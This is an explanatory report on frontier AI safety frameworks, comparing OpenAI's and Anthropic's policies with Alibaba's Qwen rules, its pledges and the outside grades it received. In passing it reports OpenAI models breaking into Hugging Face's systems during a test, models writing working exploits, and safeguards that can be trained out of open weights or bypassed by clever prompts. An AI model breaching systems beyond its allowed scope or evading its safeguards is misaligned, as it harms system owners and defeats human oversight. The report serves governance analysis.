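# Why Alibaba has published no frontier safety framework for Qwen

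## What is a frontier safety framework?

Alibaba Group is a Chinese technology company, founded in Hangzhou in 1999 and best known for its online marketplaces. Its cloud-computing business, Alibaba Cloud, rents computing power to other companies and sells them AI services. Alibaba Cloud launched Qwen, the group's main family of AI models, in 2023, and Qwen models are now among the most capable and most widely used in the world. Many have open weights, which means Alibaba puts the model files online for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot recall them afterwards.

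A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy for handling severe risks from its most capable ("frontier") models. It states in advance which dangerous abilities would lead the developer to add protections, hold back a release or stop training. Several of Alibaba's competitors have published one, but Alibaba is not known to have done so or to have explained why. How much this matters depends partly on how useful the existing frameworks are.

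### How a framework works

The core of most frameworks is an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer will do Y before going further. The developer chooses X by starting from a threat model, which is a plausible way an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, a small group might want to release a pathogen but lack the laboratory skill. The developer works out what a model would have to be able to do to make up for that lack, and writes it down as a capability threshold. METR's comparison of published policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), quotes Google DeepMind's definition of a threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable paths.

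A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Developers therefore run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer applies safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do with it, restricting who gets access, or guarding the weights against theft. Finally, someone has to read the test results and rule on them. This step matters a lot because the results are often ambiguous and the company's leaders generally want to release the model.

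### OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one of the more detailed examples. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the criteria in Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, to new models. By then it had begun to rewrite the document, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

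OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks areas of capability that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, a way to measure progress along that path, and a threat model in which the harm is that large. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in version 2 because it did not meet these criteria, and moved nuclear weapons to a list of areas for further research, partly because nobody can study the subject fully outside classified settings.

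In biology, the High threshold addresses the risk that terrorist attacks by non-state groups using known agents would become more likely and more frequent. A model reaches High if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. To judge whether assistance is counterfactual, it compares the person using the model with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not reach High. A model reaches the much higher Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens, or could carry out the whole engineering process itself through connected equipment.

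OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, which OpenAI calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They test skills such as troubleshooting laboratory processes and using tools, for instance to order materials online. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts.

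OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a model that refused every question about pathogens would look harmless. It also gives the model the best available supporting software. If the company plans to release the weights, the testers should also try training the model further, since anyone who downloads it could do the same. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

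The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI staff. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence. A high test score does not automatically put the model over the threshold, because the group also weighs how sound the tests were.

If the answer is yes, OpenAI must protect the model against theft to a specified standard and have safeguards against misuse in place before any outside release. It can justify the safeguards by arguing that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. A written report matches each route to harm with a safeguard and gives evidence that the safeguard works, such as how often hired attackers got past it. Monitoring and access control depend on the developer running the model on its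 own servers. Releasing the weights removes most of that protection and leaves only the safeguards trained into the model, which a determined user may be able to train out.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. A committee of OpenAI's board can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for the group.

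In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology. OpenAI says it responded by strengthening safeguards, expanding its testing and bringing in outside experts.

The Critical level has been tested harder, in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week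 pause in some training, begun after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In the same post, it promised to revise the framework.

By 1 September, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into a working attack. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated the model Critical but judged the new safeguards sufficient for release, with the strongest cyber functions initially limited to a small group of testers.

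OpenAI slowed down, at some sacrifice, but it did not stop all work on the model, and it had not yet revised the framework when the first signs of Critical capability appeared. Because the 2025 text was public beforehand, people can argue about whether OpenAI honored it.

### From one company's policy to an industry practice

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Alibaba was not among them. Four more companies joined later.

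By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Twenty companies had made the promise. None of the twelve policies came from a Chinese developer. Since then legislation has begun to matter too. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, while describing the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026) of its approach.

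METR broke the twelve policies down into nine elements. All twelve contain measures to limit the misuse of a released model, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the protection of model weights. Capability thresholds, a timetable for evaluations and conditions for holding back a release each appear in nine. Eight contain conditions for halting development, and seven contain a commitment to test models at full strength.

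These counts make the policies look more alike than they are. According to METR, three of the twelve published frameworks, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, have no capability thresholds, which are a central part of the if-then commitment. Most of the policies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and six cover the automation of AI research, but Cohere's mainly covers different kinds of serious harm, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

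Even when companies cover the same danger, they set different thresholds. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework referred to significant help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, refers to an individual with only introductory experience of biology. Meta considers whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model might fall below this threshold simply because other models already offer the same help. An outsider therefore cannot apply one company's finding to another company's threshold.

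### Weaknesses of the published frameworks

The most thorough criticism is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the AI risk management organization SaferAI. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

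The criteria are strict, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. By their figures, though, a company would score 54%, three times the median, just by copying the best practice already in use among its peers on every criterion. That gap is harder to explain by the field's youth.

Safety frameworks give few numbers for risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm a company is willing to accept, which is where numbers would matter most. Every company scored below 25% on defining it. OpenAI's framework, for example, quantifies severity in deaths and dollars but gives no figure for probability. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, a condition that reasonable people could interpret very differently. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, makes the same complaint about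 the misuse safeguards, saying that the directions are fine but that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

Stelling and colleagues also found that companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" that leave them discretion even over actions as significant as pausing development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers they have not already listed.

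Independent oversight is even weaker. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Under OpenAI's framework, the same leadership that wants to launch a model appoints the panel that reviews it and decides whether to follow the panel's advice. A board committee oversees them, but it is also part of the company.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a means for outsiders to hold them to account. Their method is limited because they scored what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do. A developer may neglect its framework, even if the framework is good. Another may have no framework but test its models carefully in private, though outsiders would then have no stated standard to check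 it against.

### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic made the strongest promise in any early framework. Its first policy defined a series of capability levels and the protections required for each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. This commitment did not depend on what anyone else did.

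Anthropic withdrew it on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy, and gave competition as the main reason. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the world could end up less safe. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

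Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for and, according to Firstpost, cited a lack of effective regulation. Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in. A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than the old binary trigger.

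A pause by a careful developer may add very little safety if a careless one takes its place at the front. That argument has some force, but every developer can make it about every other, and if they all do, no threshold will ever stop anyone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" A company that has never published a framework could fairly ask the same question.

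Anthropic kept parts of the practice. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provision for external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The policy had reached version 3.3 by late May (Anthropic). The change makes METR's count out of date, because METR had included Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

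A clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework says the company may lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections (OpenAI). OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. The clause also means that a developer without a framework can affect OpenAI's safeguards. In principle, the release of an open-weight Qwen model could trigger it.

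Companies' actions have not simply followed their promises. OpenAI paused unilaterally in the summer of 2026, half a year after Anthropic explained why it would no longer promise a unilateral pause. OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, OpenAI favored slowing frontier development through collective action among developers combined with government intervention. That position leaves open what a single company should do in the meantime.

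### A checklist for comparing documents

Companies use many names for these policies, such as "preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy" and "risk management framework", so a document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is a frontier safety framework. The following questions apply to any document, or set of documents, a developer has published.

1. **Severe harm.** Does the developer define it, and with numbers?
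2. **Threat models.** Which routes to catastrophe does it describe, and do they include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control?
3. **Capability thresholds.** Does it state, before a model gets there, what level of ability would require a response?
4. **Evaluations.** Does it test for those abilities at full strength, at stated times, and with further training if it will release the weights?
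5. **Safeguards.** Does each threshold have its own required protections, and would they still work on a model that anyone can download?
6. **Stopping conditions.** When would it hold back a release or halt training, and does the answer depend on competitors?
7. **Decision-makers.** Who rules on the evidence, and can anyone without a stake in the launch overrule them?
8. **Disclosure.** Does it publish results for each major model, and does anyone outside the company review them?
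9. **Revision.** When it changes the policy, does it list the changes and give reasons?

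## What has Alibaba published instead?

The most direct evidence that Alibaba has no public framework is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year to grade the safety practices of leading AI companies. The July 2026 edition, based on evidence gathered up to 3 June, found that Alibaba Cloud "has no published framework" and recommended that the company publish one.

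The institute also sent the companies a survey that included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. A company could have described an internal policy there. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai responded. Alibaba did not, and it does not appear to have commented elsewhere on its lack of a published framework. It may still have an unpublished one.

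The June finding may be out of date. The institute gave DeepSeek, one of Alibaba's Chinese rivals, the same recommendation, and DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks around the start of December. Ma (2026) reported this on 8 December in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Ma mentions Alibaba only as one of several companies that had "reportedly disclosed new safety restrictions". The article is a friendly survey of what Chinese companies are doing about safety, so Ma would probably have included an Alibaba framework if one had been published by then.

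### Rules for people who use Qwen

Alibaba's *Model Governance* web page is the closest thing it has published to a general safety policy. The page begins with six principles: people-centricity, inclusion and integrity, privacy protection, safety and reliability, trustworthiness and controllability, and open co-governance. Alibaba says it applies these throughout a model's life, and it divides its safety work into stages, from algorithm design and training through safety evaluation to content generation and user guidance.

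The page also prohibits using Qwen to produce child sexual abuse material, to collect personal data or identify faces without consent, to promote violence, terrorism or self-harm, to commit fraud or spread disinformation, or to help with human trafficking. Employers and schools may not use it to infer people's emotions unless the law allows it.

Alibaba also sets rules for what it calls high-risk situations, meaning sensitive settings rather than dangerous abilities. A licensed professional must oversee any medical use. Users must not interfere with critical systems such as power grids, healthcare databases and voting machines, and should avoid using Qwen for official law enforcement or predictive policing without explicit permission.

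The main dangers covered by frontier safety frameworks hardly appear in these rules. Alibaba does not name biological or chemical weapons among the prohibited uses, though using Qwen to grow a pathogen would break the general ban on causing harm. Cyberattacks are covered only indirectly, through the rule on critical systems and a general ban on bypassing security safeguards. The protections for children are much more specific. They include restrictions on photorealistic images of minors and systems that block unsafe prompts and outputs.

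Alibaba enforces the rules through automated checks, human review and user reports. Possible penalties include warnings, content removal, account limits, legal action and, for serious or repeated violations, loss of access. The text gives the power to investigate and punish to "the Qwen model", which presumably means the company that runs it. Alibaba does not name a team or an official who makes these decisions.

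All of this restricts users, whereas a capability threshold restricts the developer. Suppose a future Qwen model could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. A novice who asked for that help would break Alibaba's rules and could lose their account, but Alibaba would not break any of these rules by releasing the model. A framework like OpenAI's requires the company to check for that ability before release and add safeguards if it finds it, even if nobody has tried to misuse the model. If the company fails to do so, outsiders can point to the broken promise.

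Alibaba describes Qwen as a tool to be used lawfully and safely, "with responsibility always resting with the people and organizations who deploy it". This is a fairly sensible division of labor for a hospital that uses Qwen to summarize patient notes, because the hospital knows its patients and Alibaba doesn't. It does much less to stop someone who wants to kill thousands of people and will ignore the terms of use.

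The penalties also have little effect on someone who has downloaded an open-weight Qwen model, because that person can use it without an account that Alibaba could suspend. Alibaba could still sue if it found out about a violation.

Usage rules are still useful because they give a company grounds for cutting off a user who is clearly misusing its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have them too, but each also publishes a frontier safety framework.

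### Pledges and technical measures

In December 2024, Alibaba also joined 16 other Chinese companies in signing the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges that was revised in July 2025. As of June 2026, Alibaba had still not published a frontier safety framework.

Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, which McGuinness's *Qwen Goes to the Max* describes as Qwen's first guardrail model. A guardrail model runs alongside another model to catch unsafe text. According to BestHub's *Inside Qwen's Midnight Release*, Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labeled examples and offers it in three sizes, with a variant that checks a reply piece by piece as the other model writes it.

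The measures closest to a frontier safety framework came with Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November 2026. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alibaba had removed training data aimed at improving the model's cyberattack skills but kept data for defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws. Alibaba also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. So it now publicly treats some of the standard frontier dangers as the developer's responsibility, even though its rules for users do not name those dangers.

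Removing material on attacks from the training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse. A model that refuses may still have the ability, and a clever prompt can sometimes bring it out. A model that has seen little material on attacks should have less of that ability, although it may infer some of what is missing from its general knowledge of code. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

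The harder problem is that attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Finding an unknown flaw in a browser is the first step in both fixing it and exploiting it, so a model trained only for defense could still do the first half of what OpenAI's Astra did. How much Alibaba's filtering achieves therefore depends on where Alibaba drew the line between defensive and offensive data, and on whether the finished model stays on the defensive side of it.

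Alibaba also gave some test results to the news agency Reuters. According to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026), the company said its internal tests of Qwen4-Max showed no sign that the model would make users significantly better at dangerous tasks. It also said the model scored 14.7% on a test of secure code generation, up from 8% for its predecessor. Reuters did not independently verify these results.

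The statement about dangerous tasks resembles the reasoning in a frontier safety framework. It addresses roughly the same question as OpenAI's High threshold for biology, but OpenAI specified in advance what kind of help would count, who would be receiving it and what to compare it with. Alibaba specified none of these and did not define "significantly". It also did not indicate what it would have done if the tests had shown the opposite.

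It also matters which version of the model Alibaba tested. OpenAI tests one that almost never refuses. If Alibaba ran its tests after the new safety training, the reassuring result may partly reflect refusals. This is less worrying for Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba is keeping the weights and can restrict how people use the model. But Radar Digital reports that Alibaba intends to release smaller Qwen4 models with open weights, on no fixed date, and for those models the underlying ability is what matters.

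The secure-code score nearly doubled, though from a low base. Tests of this kind usually measure whether the code a model writes is free of security flaws. That matters to a business that plans to use the code, but is poor evidence about whether the model could help an attacker.

### How the material compares with the checklist

Neither the rules for users nor the measures announced for Qwen4-Max include a capability threshold or a condition for stopping. The Qwen4-Max column is based on press accounts of the launch, so "none reported" there does not establish that none exist.

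| Question | Alibaba's rules for using Qwen | Qwen4-Max measures, as reported by Stan and Radar Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Many harmful uses, with no scale of severity | Names types of risk, with no scale of severity |
| Threat models | No route to catastrophe; a ban on interfering with critical systems | Weapons and cyberattacks in outline; nothing reported on loss of human control |
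| Capability thresholds | None | None reported |
| Evaluations | "Safety Evaluation Phase" is a listed stage of development | Internal evaluations of help with dangerous tasks; no method reported |
| Safeguards | Moderation, human review, limits on accounts | Filtered cyber data, extra safety training, closed weights |
| Stopping conditions | None for Alibaba; users can lose access | None reported |
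| Decision-makers | None named | None reported |
| Disclosure | No test results | One general conclusion and one secure-code score |
| Revision | Regular updates to safeguards, but no list of changes | None reported |

Safeguards are Alibaba's strongest area, but the table includes no stated link between them and the tests. Alibaba could drop the data filtering from its next model without breaking any commitment in the table.

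### What outside assessors found

The Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks. A panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts read evidence on how each company identifies, analyzes, treats and governs risk. Each panelist chose how to weight the indicators, and the published grade is an average.

Alibaba got a D- despite having no framework. The institute attributes the grade largely to Chinese regulation, not to the company's own leadership on safety. But regulation can't fully explain it, because DeepSeek works under the same regulation and got an F. The panel may have given Alibaba credit for what the institute calls a "two-layered safety strategy", in which one team works on the Qwen models and another on security across Alibaba. This is a guess, because the individual grades are confidential.

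Publishing a framework does not guarantee a much better grade. xAI, the American developer of Grok, has one and got a D, one step above Alibaba. The institute criticized xAI's procedures for not connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

Alibaba's other grades fit the pattern in its governance page. Its highest was a C- for current harms, a category that includes safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarking. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better. It got an F for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations, trials of how much a model helps real people, external testing and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. Its overall grade was a D-, unchanged from the previous edition, and it ranked sixth of nine.

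The Future of Life Institute did praise Alibaba for models that performed better than expected on benchmarks, and for disclosing more than its peers about "misalignment propensity", meaning how inclined a model is to act against its developers' or users' intentions. But propensity is separate from capability. A model with no harmful inclinations can still be dangerous if it gives expert help to someone who intends harm.

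These grades have some limits as evidence. The institute finished collecting material five months before the launch of Qwen4-Max, so the grades do not reflect the new safety measures. It relied on public documents and the survey, so a company that tests carefully in private and ignores the survey can look much like one that does not test. The information sharing category, where Alibaba got a D, includes indicators for engaging with the survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and whether to endorse that statement is partly a question of political opinion.

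According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), and no safety disclosure at all for 813. The other 13 presumably had some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could tie to the model.

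The percentage depends a lot on what counts as a release. The total is about 95 per company, which suggests that SemiAnalysis counted different sizes and versions of a model separately. Qwen3Guard, with three sizes and two variants, could count as six releases. If a developer tested the largest model in a family of six and published the result, the other five could still be counted as undisclosed, even though smaller models are generally less capable and less likely to be dangerous. This method makes a company like Alibaba look worse, because it releases many models at once. BestHub reported that the Qwen team announced six releases in a single night. The count also goes back to 2021, two years before anyone had published a frontier safety framework. The share for recent flagship models could be quite different from 3.6%.

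The timing of the results is harder to excuse. Only nine of the 857 models had a published result by the day of release. The other 22 results came too late to help outsiders judge whether the company should release the model. Once a model's weights are openly published, the company also can't recall it in response to a late result.

China Economic Review notes that the companies could have run tests privately, and Alibaba told Reuters about internal evaluations of Qwen4-Max. If that statement is accurate, Alibaba does at least some testing for dangerous capabilities, and its low disclosure rate does not show that it fails to test. But Alibaba gave only a one-sentence conclusion, which leaves outsiders almost nothing to check.

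Outsiders would have similar trouble checking the claim about training data. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers on yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The first sixteen questions in its *Alibaba Transparency Report* concern training data, and Alibaba got a point on three. It disclosed how much data it had used, where its machine-generated data came from and what that data was for. It got no points for disclosure about web crawling, licensed data, the pay and conditions of data workers, or how it processed the data.

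The assessment relies mainly on the technical report for Qwen3, an earlier generation of models. In that report, the Qwen team described a system that had labeled more than 30 trillion tokens, the small units of text that models learn from, by attributes including educational value, subject and safety. A developer with such labels could plausibly find and remove attack-related material, which makes the claim about Qwen4-Max easier to believe. But Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba no credit for explaining its processing methods because the team had not specified them. Without such detail for Qwen4-Max, an outsider cannot tell how much attack material Alibaba removed or how it decided what counted as defensive.

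## Is Qwen capable enough to need one?

Frontier safety frameworks deal with abilities that the leading models usually reach first. A developer whose models trail the leaders could argue that it doesn't need thresholds yet and can write them once the leading developers have learned which dangers are real and which safeguards work. Alibaba does not appear to have made this argument. When it launched Qwen4-Max, it said the model scored near the top of coding benchmarks and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, as Stan reported. The argument is still worth considering, because Qwen trails the leaders on most independent tests.

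Whether Qwen needs a framework depends on whether trailing them keeps it below the ability levels that frameworks treat as dangerous. Very little public evidence addresses this directly.

### How far Qwen trails the leaders

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it ranked fifth on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The index combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58, two points behind Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and one ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

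Qwen4-Max followed in November and scored 43, three points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026) puts it nine points above Qwen3.8-Max, which implies that the older model now scores about 34. Artificial Analysis must therefore have changed the index since August, so the lower score does not mean that the new model is worse.

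Blake (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* that Anthropic's model was leading the index on 10 November. The score of 58 is probably on the new scale, since Kimi K3 had already reached 60 on the old one. If so, Qwen4-Max launched about 15 points behind the leader, a bigger gap than that between Qwen4-Max and its predecessor.

The table adds results on narrower tests from the same accounts. Alibaba produced the last two scores itself.

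| Model | Test | Who produced the score | Qwen | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Intelligence Index, August | Artificial Analysis | 58 | Kimi K3: 60; Claude Opus 4.8: 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | GDPval-AA v2 (professional work) | Artificial Analysis | 1,739 | Claude Opus 5: 1,846; Claude Fable 5: 1,743 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | τ³-Banking (simulated customer requests) | Artificial Analysis | 51.3% | No model scored higher |
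| Qwen4-Max | Intelligence Index, November | Artificial Analysis | 43 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 |
| Qwen4-Max | WebDev Code Arena (votes on web pages) | Arena | 1,750 | Sixth, between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Qwen4-Max | DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | Alibaba | 75.7 | Claude Opus 5.5: 74.2 |
| Qwen4-Max | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | Alibaba | 48.5 | Kimi K3.1: 67.2; Claude Opus 5.5: 59.6 |

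Alibaba's own scores are mixed. Qwen4-Max's 1.5-point lead on DeepSWE is small enough that a different test setup might reverse it. Its Terminal-Bench score, 11 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, is easier to believe because Alibaba had no reason to understate it. The Terminal-Bench result is probably also more relevant to safety, because it reflects command-line work and breaking into a network involves a lot of that, though neither test measures attacks.

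### Why general scores do not settle the question

A capability threshold specifies a kind of help and who receives it, such as help for a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. An index of office and coding tasks averages many unrelated skills, so a model's rank on it doesn't show whether the model can troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure.

A model's rank also doesn't show whether it has passed a threshold, because most thresholds are absolute. If the leading models are well past one, a model in tenth place may be past it too. The leading models became much more capable in 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI),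 reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards for the test.

Kimi K3's general score, just above Qwen3.8-Max's on the August index, overstated how close it was to the leading models at hacking. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The most cyber-capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

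A general score can also make a model look safer than it is. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to be about as capable overall as a model from December 2025, but about as good at cyber tasks as one from February 2026. Similarly, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it matched a model only five months older on 70 short cyber tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in the longer network simulation, so the size of the lag depends on the task even within cybersecurity.

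General ability is still a useful guide to hacking ability. The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) tested 13 models and found a strong correlation between general reasoning and success in hacking exercises. It would therefore be surprising if Qwen4-Max matched GPT-6.2 Astra as an attacker. But it might be able to do what the leading models could do six months earlier, which may be enough to cause serious harm.

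Results on one test, The Last Ones, give some idea of how quickly trailing developers catch up. UK AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. By July, Kimi K3 had also completed it, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

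Even at one success in ten, an attacker with a cheap model can afford many failures. AISI estimated that a full run of the simulation cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. On a real network, however, failed attempts may set off alarms, whereas the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts.

Biology is harder to judge. OpenAI's executives expected their upcoming models to reach the High threshold in mid-2025, and Qwen3.8-Max came out more than a year later. AISI and CAISI have estimated that leading Chinese models lag by roughly four to eight months, so Qwen3.8-Max could have been at a similar level by the time people could download its weights. This is only a possibility, because the estimates concern other companies' models and AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other abilities. Still, Qwen's rank is no reason to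 assume the model is below the threshold.

### Direct tests of Qwen

Government testers could settle much of this. Between them, AISI and CAISI have published results for models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, three of Alibaba's main Chinese rivals, but neither appears to have published an evaluation of a Qwen model released in 2026. The direct evidence comes from Chinese institutions and covers models that Alibaba has since replaced.

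The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published safety evaluations of 15 models in July 2025. Nine were Qwen models, four came from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that one model posed "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high.

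CAICT anonymized most of its results, so outsiders can't match the ratings to particular models. But at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been rated medium or high risk, because 11 models received those ratings and only six of the 15 tested came from other companies. It's unclear whether either of the two high-risk models was a Qwen model.

These ratings concern the safety of models that write code, and CAICT's "high risk" rating is not equivalent to OpenAI's High threshold. The ratings are stronger evidence of weak protections in some Qwen models in mid-2025 than of dangerous abilities in any of them. CAICT scheduled a new round of tests for June and July 2026 and invited companies to register their models.

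In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, came closer to testing for dangerous capabilities. It assessed 18 models from several countries, including six from Alibaba: three Qwen2.5 models, two Qwen3 models and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The laboratory covered seven areas of risk and used its own framework, which has two lines. Crossing the yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and crossing the red line means suspending development or deployment.

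None of the 18 models crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, so all six Qwen models were in the green zone for those two risks. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. All six Qwen models had open weights, so Alibaba could no longer have controlled the deployment of any that did belong in the yellow zone.

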